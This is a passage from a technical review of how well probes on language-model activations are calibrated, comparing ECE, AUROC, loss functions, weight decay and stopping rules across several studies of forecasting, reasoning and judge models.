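In an early study of small models, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities that GPT2-XL and GPT-J gave to answers with the scores of logistic probes on the same models' final activations. The probes were slightly more accurate. In calibration plots for GPT-J, the probes were well calibrated on all three question sets, while the model's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on science exam questions. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. They don't report an ECE, a regularization penalty or a stopping rule. Their scores aren't strictly raw, because they rescaled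 each question's scores to add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 for two competing answers would become 0.6 and 0.4.

### Forecasting probes

Sarfati and colleagues worked with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to predict news events. The model answers open questions, such as where a court hearing will take place, and states a probability that its answer is correct. It is right about 37% of the time. On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe and the stated probability ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability.

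The 3,020 forecasts come from ten attempts at each of 302 questions, and attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If the scores were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.02 with 3,020 independent forecasts and about 0.06 with 302. The observed ECE of 0.044 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration. It may also be slightly too low, because Sarfati and colleagues report their comparison of probe types, layers and reading positions on the same test questions.

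Calibration was worse on questions from other sources. The probe's ECE was 0.064 on sports questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for the model's stated probabilities.

The probe was neither linear nor small. It is a covariance probe, which computes a quadratic function of each token's activation x_i and averages it over all N tokens:

z = (1/N) Σ x_iᵀ M x_i + b, with M = L W Rᵀ

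Training adjusts all three matrices, which together have about 528,000 weights for activations of 4,096 numbers and the chosen width of 64. Apart from the offset, the logit is a product of three layers of weights, so larger weights raise it as quickly as in a network with two hidden layers.

Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe on about 47,000 forecasts, one per question, after setting aside 10% for validation. That is 11 examples per activation dimension but only 0.09 per trained weight. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 8, but they don't state the weight decay or the number of epochs for this probe.

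They credit the good calibration to choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same rule for probes with attention pooling, which were "persistently overconfident" on the same data. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most before it computes the logit. Its scores may become more extreme because it can put most of its weight on a few tokens where the training examples differ strongly, whereas the covariance probe has to average over all tokens.

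They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, using 11,835 reasoning traces from 3,945 questions. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a linear probe on the average activation had an ECE of 0.054. On GLM-4.5-Air, the ECE was 0.102 for an attention probe and 0.097 for the best linear probe. The models' stated probabilities were much less calibrated, with ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255 respectively. The weight decay of 0.01 had almost no effect on the linear probe for GLM-4.7-Flash. It would have shrunk the weights by less than 4% over the maximum of 80 epochs, so early stopping was the main limit on the size of the weights.

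A separate experiment on mathematics shows that better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 3,999 questions and tested them on harder competition problems. The probe for the original Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. The probe for a version trained to state calibrated confidence ranked better, with an AUROC of 0.929, but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.143. That version's own stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE of 0.125 after isotonic regression.

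### Probes on reasoning models

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, reconsiders it and tries again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six such models into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer. They trained probes to estimate whether that answer was correct from the last layer's activation at the end of the chunk. Each combination of model and dataset had its own probe. Three of the datasets contained mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and the fourth contained logic puzzles (KnowLogic).

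Zhang and colleagues describe the ECE as below 0.1 on new problems from the same dataset, which holds for 18 of the 24 probes. The other six range from 0.10 to 0.14, and the average over all 24 is 0.065. Four of the six are for AIME, where the test sets are small. For the five models with published counts, these sets contain 104 to 323 chunks from at most 30 problems. Even with 300 independent chunks spread over ten bins, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.06.

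For each probe, they tried 216 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, class weight and hidden-layer size, including no hidden layer. They ranked the results by validation accuracy and chose the smallest probe among the top ten. This rule selected a linear probe in 15 of 24 cases, which they take as a sign that correctness is linearly encoded. But the rule strongly favours linear probes, because it selects one whenever any appears in the top ten. In the other nine cases, all of the top ten probes had a hidden layer.

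Their loss weights correct and incorrect answers differently. If the weight on correct answers is k, the loss is lowest when each logit equals the true log-odds plus ln k, so only k = 1 gives calibrated scores. Full balancing would set k to the ratio of incorrect to correct answers, which ranged from 0.18 to 3.9 in the 20 cases with published counts. At k = 0.3, an answer with a 77% chance of being correct would score 0.5. The search also included a factor that scales this weight, and after selection k was between 0.6 and 1.4 in 15 of the 20 cases. Selecting by accuracy probably helped, because shifting the logits lowers accuracy by putting answers on the wrong side of 0.5, although accuracy is a poor guide to the length of w.

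Early stopping on validation loss limited the length of the weight vector. This is clearest in the probes for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which had weight decay of 0.01 or less and only 0.5 to 0.9 training examples per activation dimension, few enough for a hyperplane to separate any labels. Their ECE was still only 0.03 to 0.10. The probes for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had about 3.5 to 4.5 examples per dimension and did no better, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.14.

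Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning, ranked answers less well and had a higher calibration error than the probe on its reasoning counterpart. They suggest that training a model on long reasoning strengthens the signal. The amount of probe training data could also explain part of the difference, because the ordinary model gives at most 1,000 examples, one per problem, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259 chunks.

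As with the forecasting probes, calibration was worse on some other datasets. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, probes trained on GSM8K and MATH had ECEs of 0.25 and 0.28 on the harder AIME problems, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME itself. More than 70% of the answers in the GSM8K and MATH training sets were correct, but only 35% in the AIME training set, so an offset fitted to the easier problems was probably too high for AIME.

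### Log loss and squared error

Most of these probes minimise log loss, but a probe can also be trained to minimise squared error, which is the Brier score. Both losses are strictly proper. Suppose a fraction q of the statements with a given activation are true, and the probe gives them all the score p. By the earlier decomposition of the Brier score, the expected squared error is (p − q)² plus a term that doesn't depend on p, so it is lowest at p = q. The slope of the expected log loss in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p < q and positive when p > q, so the expected log loss is also lowest at p = q.

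This guarantee applies to the average loss over all possible statements, but training uses only the average over the training set. In the training set, each activation usually occurs once, with one label, so the observed fraction q is 0 or 1. Both losses are then lowest at a score of 0 or 1, and if the training set is separable, the probe can approach those scores for every statement at once.

Squared error does slow the process down if the probe still uses a logistic function. Once the signed logit m is large, the slope of the log loss is about e^(−m), but that of the squared error is about 2e^(−2m). The logit therefore grows like ½ ln t instead of ln t. For the earlier example with one true and one false training statement, the results are:

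| Training time t | Score with log loss | Score with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

If training continues, both scores approach 1. At any given stopping time, however, the loss affects sharpness, so a difference between two losses after the same number of epochs partly reflects how far training has progressed.

Without a logistic function, squared error has a minimum at finite weights, but the probe can still be overconfident. In the same example, the function 0.5 + 0.5x fits both labels exactly and gives the true statement a score of 1. If only 84% of new statements match the pattern, the ECE is 0.16.

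### Judge probes

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes of this kind on language models that judge which of two responses is better. The probe is a linear regression that estimates whether the judge's verdict is right, with its output clipped to between 0 and 1. They used 4,000 training examples, a weight decay of 0.01 and ten epochs, with no early stopping. The six main judges' activations have 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions, more than the number of training examples, so the regression could have fitted every training label exactly. The learning rate of 0.0001 and the fixed number of epochs may have prevented this.

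These judges had an ECE of 0.018 to 0.093 on new examples from the training sources and 0.048 to 0.135 on JudgeBench, a harder outside test. On RewardBench, where the judges were right more often, the ECE was 0.067 to 0.190 and the probes were underconfident. Radharapu and colleagues consider this underconfidence useful where errors have serious consequences. It would also arise if the probes had only learned a typical accuracy from harder comparisons.

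They compared squared error with cross-entropy (log loss). For the judge based on Llama 70B, the ECEs were:

| Test set | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (training source) | 0.037 | 0.164 |
| Correctness (training source) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| JudgeBench | 0.062 | 0.218 |
| RewardBench | 0.120 | 0.065 |

Squared error appears to have a large advantage on every set except RewardBench, but the comparison may be flawed. Radharapu and colleagues write that they clipped the probe's logits to between 0 and 1 and used them as confidence scores. This is appropriate for a linear regression, but for a probe trained with cross-entropy, a logit of 1 means a probability of 0.73, and clipping would give a confidence of 1. They don't make clear whether they applied a logistic function to the cross-entropy probe's logits. Other settings may also differ between experiments,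 since the squared-error probe for the Qwen 32B judge has an ECE of 0.028 on correctness in the main results and 0.081 in the comparison of losses.

They also tried focal loss, which multiplies the log loss of each example by (1 − p)^γ if the label is 1 and by p^γ if it is 0. This reduces the weight of examples that the probe already classifies well. For γ above 0, focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule. If 90% of the verdicts at some activation are right, the expected loss is lowest at a score of 0.77 for γ = 1 and 0.53 for γ = 20, one of the values they tested. (They also weighted the two labels unequally, which shifts the scores further.) A perfectly trained probe would therefore be underconfident. This can offset overconfidence from overfitting, but the two will cancel only by chance.

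In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to read the activations of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B step by step and predict whether the final answer would be correct. They describe this probe as calibrated before any temperature scaling, with ECEs of 0.014 and 0.024 for the two models. Training it with squared error instead of the original loss gave similar AUROC and calibration. They had 144,000 reasoning traces for each model, or about 56 and 35 per activation dimension. With so much data, the average training loss is probably closer to the average over all possible traces, where both losses favour the same scores.

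This probe was well calibrated overall but unreliable for some kinds of error. Subhnil and colleagues sampled new continuations from many points in each failed trace to see whether the model could still have reached the right answer. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scored at least 0.5 on 47% of the failed traces that the model could still have corrected at every point tested, and on 81% of those in which a particular step had ended nearly all chance of success. Failed traces were a minority of the data, so low scores for correct answers could offset these high scores in the average.

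### The settings side by side

The table lists the settings of most of these probes. Examples per dimension are based on the language models' published activation widths. AUROC is a rough guide to label noise. A low value means that the label is still uncertain given what the probe can use from the activations.

| Probe | Examples per dimension | AUROC | Penalty | Stopping rule | ECE, same source | ECE, other sources |
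|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-J, linear | about 2 to 3 questions | not stated (accuracy 63–89%) | not stated | not stated | plot only | not tested |
| Sarfati and colleagues, forecaster, covariance | 11 | 0.76 | not stated | lowest validation loss | 0.044 | 0.064, 0.140 |
| The same, GLM-4.7-Flash, linear | 5.8 | 0.77 | weight decay 0.01 | 8 epochs without improvement | 0.054 | not tested |
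| The same, GLM-4.5-Air, attention | 2.9 | 0.78 | weight decay 0.01 | at most 3 epochs | 0.102 | not tested |
| The same, mathematics, last token | 1.0 | 0.89, 0.93 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 0.083, 0.143 |
| Zhang and colleagues, linear or small network | 0.5 to 4.5 | about 0.7 to above 0.9 | weight decay 0.001 to 0.1 | validation loss, at most 200 epochs | 0.01–0.14 | 0.04–0.31 (one model) |
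| Radharapu and colleagues, linear regression | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.52–0.71 on JudgeBench | weight decay 0.01 | ten epochs | 0.018–0.093 | 0.048–0.190 |

Raw scores can be close to calibrated without a strong penalty, many examples per dimension, or a linear probe. Where the weight decay is known, it was often too weak to matter, although half of the probes by Zhang and colleagues used 0.1, a substantial penalty in PyTorch's standard Adam. Some of the best-calibrated judge probes had fewer than one example per dimension.

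Limited training is more consistent across these probes. Every probe in the table with a known stopping rule either used validation loss to decide when to stop or trained for at most ten epochs. The medical probe, by contrast, ran its solver for up to 1,000 iterations with a weak penalty, and Kale doesn't report a stopping rule for the badly calibrated networks. But none of these studies varied the stopping rule alone, and the attention probes show that stopping on validation loss doesn't always prevent overconfidence.

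The results also come from test data that resemble the training data. ECE rose on data from most other sources, sometimes severalfold. Neither a penalty nor a stopping rule can prevent this if the share of correct answers changes.

### Why noisy labels keep the weights finite

Suppose ten forecasts have almost the same activation, and seven turned out right. A linear probe must give all ten nearly the same logit, so together they act like the training target of 0.7 discussed earlier. Their average log loss is lowest at a logit of 0.85, and raising the logit to 5 would increase it from 0.61 to 1.51. If all ten forecasts were right, a larger logit would always lower the loss.

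Noise has this effect only if the probe can't isolate the three exceptions. With thousands of dimensions and few examples, it can usually find a direction in which those three differ from the other seven, and give them low scores. With more examples per dimension, there are too many exceptions to isolate. If the signal allows an AUROC of at most 0.78, the separability threshold is about 2.4 examples per dimension by Candès and Sur's formula. The linear probes on GLM-4.7-Flash had 5.8, well above the threshold, so their loss probably had a minimum at finite weights even without a penalty. The judge probes were below it, as was the medical probe with 0.2 to 0.35, so noisy labels alone couldn't limit the confidence of a logistic probe on such data.

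Datasets of simple true and false statements lack this protection even when they are large. The labels are undisputed for statements such as "Chicago is in Canada", and if the language model represents such facts clearly, one direction may separate true from false without exception. Adding more statements then leaves the separation intact, and an unpenalized probe's logits keep growing. The extreme scores may be correct on new statements of the same kind, because the probe is rarely wrong, but the same large weights can produce confident mistakes on statements that the model represents less clearly. Nothing in the original training data would have prevented those mistakes.
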